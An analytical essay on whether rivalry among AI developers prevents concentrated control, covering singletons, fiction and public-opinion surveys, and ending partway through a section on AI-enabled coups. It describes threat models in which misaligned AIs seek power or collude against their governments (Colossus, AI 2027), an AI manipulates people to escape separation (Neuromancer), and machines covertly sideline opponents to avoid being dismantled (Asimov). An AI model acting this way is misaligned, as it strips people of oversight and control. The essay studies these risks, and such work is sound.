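# The idea of a single all-powerful AI, and whether competition among AI developers prevents concentrated control

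## What it would mean for one AI, or a few people, to hold control

In debates about artificial intelligence, concentrated control means that one AI, or a very small group of people, makes the important decisions and no one else can check them. According to *Extreme power concentration*, a survey of the problem by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, no single institution makes all the important decisions today, not even the most powerful government. The worry is that AI could change this, because someone who controls enough capable AI systems would need far fewer people to run a company, an economy or an army.

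People who fear that a machine will rule the world are often told that too many companies are building AI for that to happen. This answer has prominent backers. In August 2025 David Sacks, then the White House special adviser for AI and crypto, wrote on X that the "Doomer narratives were wrong", a post that Axios covered in *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025). In November 2026 OpenAI wrote in *People must remain in control of the future* that commercial competition "helps prevent a concentration of power".

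### Three claims in one reply

Sacks laid out the reasoning more fully than most people do, and Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025) reprinted all of it. He noted that the leading models had similar test scores, that the companies kept overtaking one another, and that several major American companies were competing hard to build the best models. He thought that having several strong private companies makes it harder for corporate and state power to merge into a system of censorship and control.

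So the reply contains three claims: that there are many developers, that they will stay close to one another in capability, and that rivals would stop a government, a company or an AI that tried to take control. Any of them can be true while the next is false. Twenty companies might build AI with one of them two years ahead of the rest, or all twenty might be about equally capable but take orders from the same ministry. Only the third claim is directly about control, and people argue for it least, with Sacks giving it a couple of sentences.

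He did hedge the other two, writing that the race "could change" and that the market might shrink to a small number of players once the investment boom ends. He reasoned that companies could not keep leapfrogging each other if one of them had achieved a rapid take-off, in which AI does the research that makes better AI and the leader pulls far ahead (others call this an intelligence explosion). The leapfrogging is good evidence that no take-off had happened by August 2025, but much weaker evidence about whether one will happen later.

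### Developers, models and compute

The AI models discussed here are programs whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called parameters or "weights". Training sets these numbers. A computer runs the model on examples or practice tasks, scores the output, adjusts the numbers slightly to improve the score, and repeats this an enormous number of times. Compute is the computing power used to train a model and to run the finished model for its users. Analysts often count it in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the power of a single Nvidia H100 chip.

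A frontier developer is an organisation whose best general-purpose model is at or near the highest capability available at the time. A developer that stops improving its models can therefore drop out of the group as others advance. A developer's lag is the time it needs to match a level of capability that another developer has already reached.

Most frontier developers keep their best models on computers they control and sell access to them. With an open-weight model, anyone can download and run the trained parameters, though developers usually don't release the training data or code. OpenAI released two open-weight models in 2025 but kept its most powerful ones closed (Wheatley, 2026, *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered*). People who download a model can also modify it, and the developer has no practical way to recall the copies. For this reason, the blog post *Common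 AI Narratives are Wrong (Video and Part 1)* treats open-weight models as a main obstacle to anyone monopolising AI.

Releasing a model for anyone to download makes it harder to monopolise, but the people who download it can still have unequal power because they have unequal amounts of compute. Someone with a million chips can run vastly more copies of the model than someone with ten, and can set all of them to work on the same project.

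### Unipolar, multipolar, singleton

In a unipolar outcome, one AI system, company or state is far more powerful than all the others combined. In a multipolar outcome, several of them hold comparable power. Multipolar outcomes can differ widely. The essay *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026) distinguishes an oligopoly, where a few AIs compete and each must account for what the others do, from a world of countless AIs, which is better described with the tools economists use for large populations.

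"Singleton", a term introduced by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, is stricter than "unipolar". *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines it as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any threat to its own supremacy, internal or external, and can control the major features of its domain, including taxes and territory. A state far stronger than every other state would not qualify if the others could still hurt it badly enough to deter it. It would also need a decisive strategic advantage, which is a technological lead large enough to dominate everyone else.

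On Bostrom's definition, a singleton could be a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship or a superintelligent machine. It could even be a moral code that spreads until everyone finds it worthwhile to obey and enforce it. People within a singleton could pursue quite different aims, as they do in a liberal democracy, and elect the representatives who decide its policy. A world republic whose voters and courts can overrule its leaders is therefore a singleton without concentrated control in the sense used here.

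Bostrom saw real advantages in a singleton. It could end arms races, which independent states find very hard to do by agreement. His main objection is that a bad singleton would face none of the outside pressures that states face today. When a state adopts a ruinous policy, its rivals overtake it, some of its people leave, and those who remain can see that things go better elsewhere.

Whether a multipolar world would be safer is a separate dispute from whether it is likely. *Two AI futures to choose from* argues that it would be safer, because plural societies have proved resilient and some of the worst catastrophes of the last century came from too much power in one place. A reader replied that nobody would feel safer for having a diversity of nuclear and biological weapons. According to the textbook site AI Safety Book, decentralised development makes an AI singleton less likely, but wide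 access to powerful AI raises the risk of misuse by members of the public, while tight control raises the risk of misuse by officials and elites.

### Who could hold control, and what kind of power it would be

Either an AI or a person could hold control. A misaligned AI, meaning one that pursues aims its developers and users did not intend, might escape human direction and become dominant. The person could be the head of a company whose AI systems are far better than everyone else's, or a head of government who uses loyal AI to replace the officials and soldiers who might otherwise refuse an order (an AI-enabled coup). In the August 2026 interview that Wheatley reported, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, distinguished the fear that an AI will escape human control from the fear that a handful of companies or people will control AI. He added that the first fear could bring about the second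 outcome if it leads people to give up their liberty for safety.

An alliance between a government and the companies that supply it could also hold control. Sacks thought this combination of corporate and state power was the most likely dystopia.

In gradual disempowerment, people slowly lose influence as AI replaces them in the economy, culture and government, without any single seizure of power. This is not strictly concentration of control, since nobody need end up holding it, but it is relevant here because competition may make it worse. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* describes how AIs that spend effort on human wishes may lose ground to competitors that spend all their effort on expanding.

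"Power" is just as loose a word as "control". Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, adapt a definition from the sociologist Max Weber, on which power is an actor's ability to get the outcomes it favours even when others resist. They then sort it into kinds. For judging the "many developers" reply, the ones to keep apart are these:

- Market power is a firm's ability to raise prices or let quality slip without losing its customers to a competitor.
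- Political power is the ability to make the rules that other people live under.
- The power to compel is what armies and police have, the ability to make people comply by force.

Stead and Hobbs add control over what people know and believe, which can feed any of the others.

One kind of power can affect another, since wealth brings political influence and governments can break up monopolies. But people often cite studies of one kind as if they settled questions about another. Goldstein and Salib (2026), writing in a law review, argue that it may help if AI companies have some market power, because the prospect of monopoly profit encourages innovation. CSET's *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition* is more critical of large firms, which it says can use their control of computing infrastructure, data, models and distribution to keep newcomers out. The think tank Chatham House forecasts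 a multipolar AI industry that one or two actors will find harder to dominate. All three sources are largely about prices, products and innovation, and they could be right about the market without settling who would have authority over whom.

Suppliers can compete with each other while their customer holds concentrated control. Suppose ten arms makers all supply one army. They compete fiercely, prices are low, and a competition regulator would have no objection. The army still has all the weapons, and whoever commands it can compel everybody else, including the arms makers. Competition even helps the commander a little, because if one arms maker disapproves of the army's plans and refuses to deliver, it loses the contract to the other nine. A sole supplier that refused could leave the army short of weapons.

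A government could have the same relationship with AI developers, by buying from all of them or by putting them all under its orders. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* examines a more drastic step, which is to merge the Western projects that aim to build human-level AI. It argues that a merger would probably concentrate power further, partly because no rival Western project would remain and partly because the merged project would be more closely integrated with the US government. That integration can also happen without a merger, as it did with the arms makers.

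The comparison with arms makers fails in one respect. An arms maker loses control of a rifle when it sells it, but an AI company that runs a model on its own computers can see something of what a customer does with it and can cut the customer off. If the major developers all cut off the same customer, they would have a veto that arms makers lack. A developer that releases a model's weights gives up most of this control, much as an arms maker does when it sells a rifle.

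### What the evidence can and cannot show

The claim that there are many developers is the easiest of the three to check, because market data show who sells what. Deciding what to count is harder. A hundred products built on the same three models amount to three suppliers of AI, and ten developers that all buy from one chip maker share a vulnerability. A count also describes the market at only one point in time. Economic models can estimate how many developers the market will be able to support, but the estimates depend on assumptions about future training costs and revenue.

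The usual evidence that developers will stay close is benchmarks, standard tests on which researchers compare models. These give a fair record of past lags among models that outsiders can test, but companies also use some models they have not released, as 80,000 Hours points out, so the true gap may be wider than the public one. More seriously, the record comes from a period in which people did much of the research, and it may be a poor guide to one in which AI does nearly all of it. Cotra (2026), in *Could a company overpower nations?*, accepts that the top few companies have been within months of each other but still thinks the leading one could gain unprecedented power. Forecasts for such a period therefore have to rely on theory. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* names the quantities that would decide the matter, chiefly the size of the lead and how fast AI can improve itself within that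 time. Such a theory can show under what conditions a small lead would grow, but not that those conditions hold.

The claim that rivals would stop a takeover is the hardest to test, because nobody has yet attempted one with advanced AI. Rivals would have to notice the attempt in time and have both the means and the will to resist. In *AI: OpenAI's 'Trillion AIs' Future*, the blogger Michael Parekh (2026) repeats his view that among billions of AIs, any one of them is as unlikely to take over the world as any one human. His view assumes that the AIs are roughly equal in strength and do not side with each other. Cotra questions the second assumption, arguing that if the AI systems running the American and Chinese militaries were both badly misaligned, they might cooperate to disempower both governments, even if their goals differed.

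In a thought experiment from *The Polarity Problem*, each new human-level AI has a ten percent chance of sharing humanity's values. If there is only ever one, it will probably not share them. If there are ten, and their values are independent of each other, the chance that at least one shares humanity's values rises to about 65 percent, but it is also practically certain that at least one does not. The result then depends on whether the friendly AIs can restrain the rest, which depends partly on whether attack or defence has the advantage. If all ten were trained so similarly that their values match, the chance that any of them shares humanity's values is still only ten percent.

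Experiments can examine that last possibility by testing whether models from different developers make the same mistakes or collude when given the chance. But the stakes in a laboratory are tiny, and a model that behaves well there might not do so if it could gain control of an army. History includes real seizures of power and government takeovers of technology, but all of them depended on soldiers and engineers who could have refused. Scenario studies leave out that dependence, and they can show that a route to control is coherent but not how probable it is.

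These methods barely cover the case in which a rival is disabled before it can react. In October 2026, The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI* reported that Altman had told his staff about three proposals the industry had discussed for developing AI safely. In one, a single firm "melts everyone else's GPUs", the chips that run its competitors' AI.

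## Stories and public opinion: why people picture a single ruling AI

The argument that too many companies are building AI for any one system to take control is a response to the idea of a single machine that rules everyone. That idea is much older than any AI company, and most of the research on it comes from literary scholars and survey researchers.

### Three hundred works, four hopes and four fears

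*Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality* (Cave and Dihal, 2019) surveys 300 works of fiction and nonfiction and identifies four hopes about AI, each with a matching fear. The hope for a much longer life comes with the fear of losing one's identity. People who hope to be free of work also fear becoming redundant. An AI that satisfies every desire might leave people with no need for each other. The last pair is "dominance", the hope that AI will give its owners power over others, and "uprising", the fear that it will turn against them. In each pair, whether people get what they hoped for or what they feared depends on control of the AI.

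This classification reflects the judgment of two readers, and others might have drawn the lines elsewhere. Its claims are about stories told in the English-speaking West. It sorts those stories by people's hopes and fears, not by how many machines end up in charge. It therefore supports the claim that losing control of AI is an old and common theme, but it doesn't show how common stories about a single ruling AI are.

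The dominance and uprising pair fits the *Terminator* films well. The American military builds Skynet, a computer system, to defend the country, and Skynet then tries to exterminate humanity. But dominance is a hope only for whoever owns the AI. If the owner uses obedient machines to crush everybody else, as in an AI-enabled coup, dominance has worked as planned, but the result for the rest of the population may be as bad as an uprising.

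A second survey, the Royal Society's *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter* (2018), summarises four workshops held in Cambridge and London in 2017 and 2018. It was a joint project with Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence and is not presented as a systematic review. At the workshops, more than 150 people, including AI researchers, film scholars, journalists and politicians, discussed how stories portray AI. The participants thought that English-language stories usually give AI a human body and tend towards either utopia or disaster. One speaker had analysed more than 100,000 film subtitles and found that control, or the loss of it, kept coming up in films about AI.

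People can lose control to machines without a single machine being in charge. In Karel Čapek's 1920 play *R.U.R.*, which introduced the word "robot", the rebels are a class of artificial workers. In *Life, but not as we know it*, Goode (2018) follows the uprising story from Čapek to the present and describes the enemy in *Terminator* as a "group mind" and the one in *The Matrix* as a hive mind. In these later films, many machine bodies serve a single will.

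Goode also thinks that science fiction has explored questions about the human species, such as what makes us unique, more than questions about power and inequality among people. A story about humanity against the machine hardly needs to establish who owned the machine beforehand, although ownership is very important when asking whether competition between owners would have helped.

### Why one ruler and not many

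Writers have suggested several explanations, and most of them are conjecture.

One explanation is that a plot needs an antagonist. According to the Royal Society report, storytelling favours conflict, stories about perfect worlds are dull, and film and television need bodies that audiences can see. In the University of Cambridge's *From Homer to HAL*, Dihal makes a similar point about Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, the rules meant to keep his fictional robots safe: "If Asimov's Laws worked perfectly there would be no story!" This is plausible, but nobody in the workshops tested it. It also explains why the machine is dangerous better than why there is only one, since *R.U.R.* has plenty of conflict and many robots.

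People also read minds and motives into things that move or talk. In 1944 Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed students a short film of two triangles and a circle moving around, and nearly all of them described it as a story about characters who wanted things. This tendency may make it easy to imagine that a computer wants power, but it doesn't explain why people imagine only one such computer, or why they imagine it as a tyrant. Heider and Simmel's students saw three characters. And according to the Royal Society report, Japanese fiction also tends to give AI a body, but more often portrays it as a friend or a tool.

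One historical explanation is that early computers were few and huge, and many belonged to governments, so a writer in the 1950s who imagined a very powerful computer would naturally imagine a single installation backed by a state. This is a guess about what writers had in mind, and the dates fit it only partly. E. M. Forster's *The Machine Stops*, in which all of humanity depends on one worldwide machine and comes to worship it, appeared in 1909, decades before electronic computers. The first *Terminator* film came out in 1984, when, as Goode notes, personal computers were spreading quickly. If hardware had shaped the picture, one would expect stories to have replaced the single ruling machine with many at about that time, but the machine became networked and still had a single will.

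Religion is another possible source of the idea. Goode traces the rebellious machine back to Prometheus, the Golem and the Garden of Eden, and medieval scholars such as Roger Bacon were rumoured to have made a bronze head that could answer any question. An essay from the Social Science Research Council uses millenarianism, the belief that an upheaval will transform society completely, to interpret the idea of an AI apocalypse. Lindsay (2025), in *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, treats expectations of human-level AI as a doctrine about the end of the world. These similarities are real, but they don't show that the idea of a single ruling AI came from religion. Each source also resembles only part of that idea. The Golem is a creation its maker can't control, and millenarianism predicts a great upheaval. The bronze head is the only example close to an all-knowing machine, but it had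 no power over people.

Finally, non-fiction also tends to describe a single superintelligence, meaning an AI that surpasses people at every kind of thinking. James O'Sullivan's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (December 2025) traces the idea from Cold War strategists and the mathematician John von Neumann to I. J. Good in the 1960s and Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Good's 1965 paper was about "the first ultraintelligent machine", and people have written about "the" superintelligence ever since. Good and Bostrom focused on a single machine because, they argued, it might set off an intelligence explosion and leave everything else behind. Their argument resembles the plot of a film, but that has no bearing on whether it is sound.

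Non-fiction doesn't always picture superintelligence as a single AI either. Glen Weyl, an economist at Microsoft Research, said in a talk covered by the Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence* (2025) that superintelligence has existed for thousands of years as a collective system, not a separate machine.

Commercial incentives help sustain the image of a single ruling AI. Studios like to approve films that resemble earlier successes. According to the Royal Society report, British news media use the Terminator as their standard illustration for stories about AI safety. In Scientific American's *How New Science Fiction Could Help Us Improve AI*, Emilia Javorsky of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns about risks from AI and other threats, complains that when the institute first began talking about AI risk, every article about its work had a Terminator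 in it.

### Do AI companies profit from the picture?

O'Sullivan, who teaches digital humanities at University College Cork, thinks the picture of a single ruling AI survives because it is useful to powerful people. He observes that the loudest warnings about superintelligence come from people who are building it, such as Sam Altman and Elon Musk. He argues that company leaders present themselves as humanity's reluctant guardians by warning of a catastrophe that only they understand. That role calls for enormous investment, little regulation and decisions made by a few people. Meanwhile, the public talks about a hypothetical machine instead of the warehouse workers whose movements software already dictates.

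In O'Sullivan's account, competition does no good. Each company justifies its speed by pointing to a rival who would be less careful, whether China, Meta or somebody unknown, so none of them can slow down. He also recalls November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed Altman. Microsoft, the company's main funder, offered to hire him and any staff who followed. Employees threatened to leave, and Altman was soon back in charge. O'Sullivan thinks this shows who really held power at a company that said it was working for humanity. The episode shows a formal check failing within one firm, but it is little evidence of what other firms would have done.

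A claim can be true even if the person making it gains from it, and Good had no AI company to promote in 1965. O'Sullivan partly accepts this. He grants that the theorists of superintelligence clarified questions about control and long-term risk, and he objects mostly to what happened to their ideas once politicians and companies took them up.

His own examples also fit badly with the idea that picturing a single ruling AI helps companies get light regulation. He cites President Biden's executive order on AI, since revoked, as a case of governments worrying about future systems at the expense of present harms. But by his description, the order placed its heaviest duties on developers of the largest models, who had to share technical information with the government. A company that wanted light regulation would have done better to describe its product as ordinary software.

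Companies can also profit from the opposite picture. When OpenAI wrote in November 2026 that commercial competition helps prevent a concentration of power, it was defending the conditions under which it does business. Self-interest is as much a reason to doubt that claim as to doubt the warnings, so we can't use it to decide which is right.

O'Sullivan is more convincing about people than about machines. He ends by asking who gets to decide what kinds of intelligence we build, and says a small corporate elite already makes too many of those decisions. A film about a rebellious computer doesn't illustrate this worry about concentrated control.

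### Stories in which the AIs have rivals

Many stories also have several powerful AIs, and some of their writers thought carefully about whether the AIs would restrain each other.

In Asimov's "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), each of the world's four regions has a Machine that plans its economy. Small things begin to go wrong, such as a canal falling behind schedule and a steelworks producing too much. The head of the world government suspects that opponents of the Machines are feeding them false data or ignoring their advice. The robot psychologist Susan Calvin works out that the Machines know about this and are causing the errors to ease those opponents out of positions of influence. The Machines' laws forbid them to let humanity come to harm, and they have concluded that humanity would suffer if anybody dismantled them.

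The system is formally decentralised, with one Machine per region, but all four obey the same laws and reason from them to the same conclusion without needing to conspire, so having four of them protects nobody. Calvin is pleased with this arrangement, in which no human can overrule the Machines or even be sure of what they are doing.

D. F. Jones's novel *Colossus* (1966), filmed in 1970 as *Colossus: The Forbin Project*, is the closest thing in fiction to a direct test of the claim that having many AI developers prevents concentrated control. The United States gives control of its nuclear missiles to a computer, Colossus, and seals it inside a mountain so that nobody can interfere with it. Almost at once, Colossus discovers that the Soviet Union has a similar machine, Guardian. According to the claim, this situation should be safe, because the two developers are about equally capable and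 their governments distrust each other.

The machines ask for a communication link, and the governments allow it. The two computers begin with simple arithmetic and soon reach mathematics that no human can follow. This frightens the governments, and they cut the link. The machines respond by launching missiles, and the governments restore the link. From then on, Colossus and Guardian act as one system and give orders to both countries.

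The rival governments in this story notice the danger early, put aside the Cold War and act together, but they fail because they have already given the machines control of the missiles. The machines have no reason to share their owners' quarrel. Each has the job of preventing an attack on its own side, and the surest way to do that is to take the decision away from both governments. Cotra has much the same worry about American and Chinese military AIs, which might cooperate against their own governments if they were badly misaligned. A novel can't show that real systems would behave like this, but it illustrates why the argument that AIs have rivals is incomplete until somebody explains why they would stay rivals.

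William Gibson's *Neuromancer* (1984) also has two AIs, both owned by one wealthy family, and a police force whose job is to stop AIs from growing too powerful. The two AIs are kept separate as a safeguard, but one of them, Wintermute, gets around this by hiring and manipulating a group of criminals to free it and join it to the other.

In Dan Simmons's *Hyperion* (1989) and its sequel, power is divided among AIs, but humans still have very little control. The AIs of the TechnoCore became independent of humans long ago and have split into factions. One wants to wipe humanity out, another wants to keep it going, and a third cares mainly about building a godlike intelligence. Their disagreement gives the human characters some room for manoeuvre, but people have no vote on what happens to them and for a long time don't know that the AIs are arguing about it.

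Iain M. Banks's Culture novels are the most cheerful of these stories. Thousands of enormously capable AIs, called Minds, run a rich and tolerant civilisation. The Royal Society report calls the novels the most sustained fictional treatment of a society governed by benevolent, distributed AI. In *Excession* (1996), a few Minds secretly provoke a war that they think is justified, and other Minds find them out. This is a rare case in fiction of AIs checking each other. It works because nearly all the Minds are decent and wish people well from the start, which Banks could assume without explaining how anyone achieved it.

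*The Digital Tech Broligarchy's Interest in Left-Wing Science Fiction* (Boucher and McAvan, 2026) reports that Musk, Altman, Mark Zuckerberg and Jeff Bezos have all named Banks among their preferred reading. So at least some of the people who run AI companies have read about a world with many powerful AIs as well as worlds with one.

### Does fiction shape what people believe?

In *Scary Robots* (2019), Cave, Coughlan and Dihal surveyed 1,078 people in the United Kingdom about the four hopes and four fears, weighting the sample to represent the population. The 85 percent who had heard of AI judged eight statements, shown in random order and not labelled as hopes or fears. They said whether they had come across each idea, then rated it on two ten-point scales, from concerned to excited and from unlikely to likely. The percentages below are the shares of respondents who chose one of the top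 three or bottom three points on each scale.

| Statement, shortened | Had heard it | Concerned | Excited | Likely | Unlikely |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprising: computers might become more powerful than us | 44% | 45% | 7% | 30% | 16% |
| Dominance: smarter weapons might strengthen our military | 30% | 34% | 17% | 42% | 7% |
| Obsolescence: machines might replace people in jobs and relationships | 55% | 51% | 8% | 35% | 12% |
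| Ease: computers might do more everyday tasks for us | 53% | 13% | 29% | 48% | 5% |

More people had heard of the uprising than of military dominance, and more were worried by it, but fewer thought it likely. Cave and Dihal had classed dominance as a hope, but twice as many people were worried about it as were excited by it, so respondents evidently did not assume that "our" military power would belong to them.

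None of these questions is about a single ruler. Somebody could agree that "computers" will become more powerful than us while imagining millions of unconnected ones, and computers could be more powerful without being in charge. The dominance statement was about national defence, not a small group seizing power at home. The survey's closest question to that subject was about influence. Sixty-two percent disagreed that they could affect how AI develops, and when Cave and colleagues asked why, many complained that companies would go ahead regardless or that politicians never listened.

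Only 14 respondents mentioned fiction, and they mentioned *A.I. Artificial Intelligence* more often than *The Terminator*. The researchers said 14 was too few to draw any conclusion about the influence of films.

A team at the University of Texas at Austin looked for that influence directly in a spring 2020 survey of 1,222 people in the United States, with quotas for age, education and gender (Nader, Toprac and colleagues, 2022, *Public understanding of artificial intelligence through entertainment media*). When asked what AI can do, 228 people, or 19 percent, ticked "take over the world". More than twice as many, 532, ticked "run surveillance on people", which companies and governments do with AI. The question was about what AI is capable of, not what people fear, but the answers suggest that a machine tyrant was far from most people's first thought.

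Nader and colleagues reported that people who said they learned about AI from entertainment were no more likely than others to think it could take over the world. However, 24 percent of people who thought films and games portray AI realistically said it could take over the world, compared with 19 percent of those who thought the portrayals unrealistic.

That gap is small and may be due to chance. The paper reports a p-value of .005, which would mean that a gap this large would rarely arise by chance. But a standard test on the counts printed in the paper gives about .19, which is too weak to rule chance out. The original test may have also included people with no opinion about realism, which could explain the difference. Even if the link is real, it is only a correlation. People may find *The Terminator* realistic because they already expect a machine takeover. Those who found the films realistic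 were also less likely to say that AI could carry out surveillance (45 percent against 59 percent) and more likely to be optimistic about AI in general, so their view of AI was not darker in every respect.

The Texas study doesn't support the claim that entertainment "strongly shapes" how people see AI, though Scientific American cited it as showing that. The study didn't measure what people believed before they watched anything, and its most direct test found no link between where people get their information and belief in an AI takeover.

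Experiments can separate cause from correlation, but the ones closest to this subject tested other things. In one, people who watched a full-length film with a humanoid robot in a main role had a clearer idea afterwards of what such robots are than people who watched a different film. That clearer idea was associated with more willingness to buy or use one, and the effect was still present two weeks later. *Exposure to Cinematic Depictions of Robots and Attitudes* similarly reports, in preliminary results, that people who had seen more robot films liked robots better. But these results are correlational, and people who like robots presumably choose to watch films about them.

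*It's the End of the World and They Know It* (2018) describes three experiments in which dystopian fiction, none of it about AI, made people more willing to justify radical political action, including violence, but did not lower their trust in politics. The political scientist Charli Carpenter found that survey answers about military robots stayed the same whether the question referred to a campaign against "killer robots" or "fully autonomous weapons", and concluded that people were afraid of the machines rather than the name.

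Fiction may shape what people can imagine more than what they expect. For *Envisioning AI futures* (2026), Vicsek and Pinter interviewed 60 undergraduates in Budapest, half in 2021–22 and half in 2024–25, after chatbots had become common. None studied science or engineering, and only 15 said they liked science fiction. The researchers asked the students to describe a very bad and a very good future with AI, however improbable, and asked separately what they expected to happen.

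The students found it easy to describe bad futures, and many first thought of *The Terminator*. One described a civil war between people and robots, followed by a robot dictatorship, and said this was probably from a film whose title he didn't know. About a third simply named a film and assumed the interviewer would understand. Their descriptions of good futures were short and vague, with better healthcare and education and more security.

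Most of the students did not expect the futures shown in the films, though they thought milder versions of the same problems might be real. Sixty students in one city don't represent the public, but the interviews suggest that people who don't believe in a single ruling machine still mention it often because it is the bad future they can describe without having to work it out.

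## Scenario studies: how control could concentrate without an AI overlord

As Sienicki and Sienicki observe in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), AI could do enormous harm without being conscious or hostile, though popular accounts begin with a computer that becomes conscious and turns on its makers. Researchers who study how AI could concentrate power mostly describe other scenarios, and in several of those below, the AI does what it is told.

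Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, describe an AI takeover in three steps: people develop superhuman AI, the AI is misaligned and seeks power, and it seizes power for itself. Their coup scenario starts with the same step, but a small group controls the AI, which seizes power for that group. The AI needs much the same abilities in both cases, but in a coup it follows orders throughout.

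The table compares the overlord of fiction with the scenarios that researchers defend.

| Scenario | Who rules | How many AIs | By what means | What must be true first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fictional overlord | A machine | One, or two that merge | Control of weapons | Someone gives it the weapons and can't take them back |
| Misaligned AI takes power | An AI | One system, perhaps in many copies | Outwitting and overpowering people | AI far surpasses people and has aims nobody intended |
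| AIs make a bargain | Several AIs | Two or more | Cooperation against their own governments | Several misaligned AIs already hold real power |
| Coup with a loyal AI workforce | A head of state or senior officer | Any number, from any number of developers | Orders to robots and AI officials | AI that puts one person first has replaced soldiers or officials |
| Coup through hidden loyalties | Probably the head of an AI company | Many systems with a common origin | A secret order to AI inside the army | The army relies on those systems and inspectors miss the loyalty |
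| Coup through exclusive access | A company leader or a few officials | Many copies of the strongest AI | Hacking, new weapons or political strategy | A few people have far better AI than everyone else |
| An autocracy overtakes the democracies | An autocrat | Any number under one state | Military and economic superiority | The autocracy gains a large lead in AI |
| Gradual disempowerment | Nobody in particular | Very many | Replacing people in work, culture and government | Institutions no longer depend on people |

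People give the orders in the three kinds of coup and in the autocracy. Making AI perfectly obedient would prevent a takeover by a misaligned AI, but it would not remove those four dangers and might make them worse.

The claim that rivals would stop a takeover therefore needs checking against each scenario separately. Each check should assume the case most favorable to the claim, in which a second developer always has AI as capable as the first's.

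### A misaligned AI takes power

The scenario closest to the films is also the one that AI safety researchers have discussed longest. In *The Problem*, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) describe it for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that regards superintelligence as an extinction threat. They argue that AI won't stop at human ability, that superhuman AI is very likely to pursue goals, and that with anything like current methods those goals are very likely to be the wrong ones. They think a superhuman AI with the wrong goals would be lethal, and they expect human extinction unless governments adopt aggressive policies to prevent it.

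Their evidence is strongest for the first step. Within a year, AI went from never having won a Go match against any professional to never losing one against the strongest. But Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, and a program's success at it is weak evidence about what goals a more general AI would have.

An AI with a harmless task might still seek power, because extra resources, continued operation and freedom of action help with many tasks. Sienicki and Sienicki take this argument seriously but stress that whether an AI behaves this way depends on the system and the limits around it. They also think extinction needs a separate explanation, since people live all over the world and some might survive even an extreme disaster. Concentrated control requires less than extinction, because an AI that made every important decision would have such control even if it harmed nobody.

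A rival developer could help here if its own AI is trustworthy. Cotra says people will increasingly need AI to protect them from AI, just as police need cars to catch criminals who have cars. An equally capable AI could find the software flaws that a misaligned one might exploit, and engineers could repair them first.

However, Cotra expects developers to train their systems in broadly similar ways, so a method that produces one misaligned AI may well produce another. A tight race also gives each company less room to work on alignment and control, which is one of her reasons for doubting that governments should try to keep several companies evenly matched. Nobody knows whether the benefit of having more potential defenders outweighs the lower chance that each one is safe.

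### Two AIs make a bargain

In one ending of *AI 2027*, a scenario from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, the AI systems that run the American and Chinese militaries cooperate to take power from both governments. Cotra refers to this scenario when warning about military AIs that side with each other.

Two AIs with different goals can still both gain from a deal. Suppose each had an even chance of winning a war over the world's resources, and the war would destroy a fifth of them. By fighting, each AI would get an average of 40 percent of the original total, which is half of the remaining 80 percent. By splitting everything peacefully, each would get 50 percent. Both AIs would do better with the split, whatever they wanted the resources for, and the two governments would get nothing.

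The calculation leaves out trust. Each AI would need some assurance that the other would keep to the deal, and human states in a similar position sometimes go to war. So a bargain could benefit the AIs, but they might not reach one. Experiments on collusion between AI models are better evidence of whether they would.

Equal strength gives no protection in this scenario, because the rival's AI is the other party to the deal. It would help if one of the two AIs were loyal to its government, refused the offer and reported it, which depends on how well its developer has aligned it. A somewhat weaker AI that people could rely on might be more useful than an equally strong one with its own aims.

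### Why coups have needed people

Rulers have always depended on soldiers to fight for them, officials to carry out their orders and workers to keep the economy going, and any of these people can refuse. More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, according to Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), the full report by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar. Even attempts are rare in mature democracies. Forethought's explanation is that soldiers there are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too.

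Dictators have the same dependence in a worse form. Gunitsky (2026), in *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!*, describes what political scientists call the loyalty-competence trade-off. A general who wins wars is also best placed to overthrow the ruler, so dictators tend to appoint loyal but mediocre people, and their states govern badly as a result.

In an article for *Foreign Affairs*, Gunitsky and the security expert Bruce Schneier argue that AI lets dictators watch their subordinates more closely or replace them. For example, it can flag a change in a local official's spending without relying on informants, who have interests of their own.

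Gunitsky's title suggests some doubt about whether this would work. He begins with a fable by Stanisław Lem in which a suspicious king kills his ministers and has himself mechanically extended throughout his capital, so that nobody is left to betray him. The king then falls asleep, and his own dreams conspire against him.

Forethought is more worried. Its scenarios assume AI that surpasses top human experts in areas such as weapons development, strategic planning and hacking, and that can control robots well enough to replace soldiers. It estimates that by 2030 AI companies could probably afford to run millions or billions of copies of AI systems, if each copy needed no more computation than a human brain. It considers three ways someone could use such AI to gain political power, and a rival developer would affect each to a different degree.

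### Orders to a loyal AI workforce

A leader with lawful authority could use AI to replace people who might resist abuses of that authority. Forethought imagines a country in a tense stand-off with a rival. The country's military buys robots to replace soldiers and wants them quickly. The head of state is commander-in-chief, so his demand that the robots obey him sounds reasonable. The developers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state but never make clear which comes first, so in some circumstances the robots will carry out his illegal orders.

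In another of Forethought's illustrations, a popular president replaces civil servants with AI that puts presidential directives first and makes only minimal checks on whether they are legal. Some officials resign and the media object, but the courts allow it. Governments often leave legal powers unused because they lack the staff, and cheap AI labour would let a president use those powers in full, including to target opponents. Strikes might lose their effect because AI could do the strikers' jobs, and the president could eventually replace even the people who helped him.

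Rival developers can do least about this kind of coup, because if every robot is loyal first to the commander, it makes no difference how many companies built them. Forethought recommends that armies buy AI from several independent developers to guard against hidden loyalties. To limit a commander's power, it instead recommends dividing the command, for instance by requiring several senior officials to approve large operations and perhaps allowing a court to veto unlawful ones.

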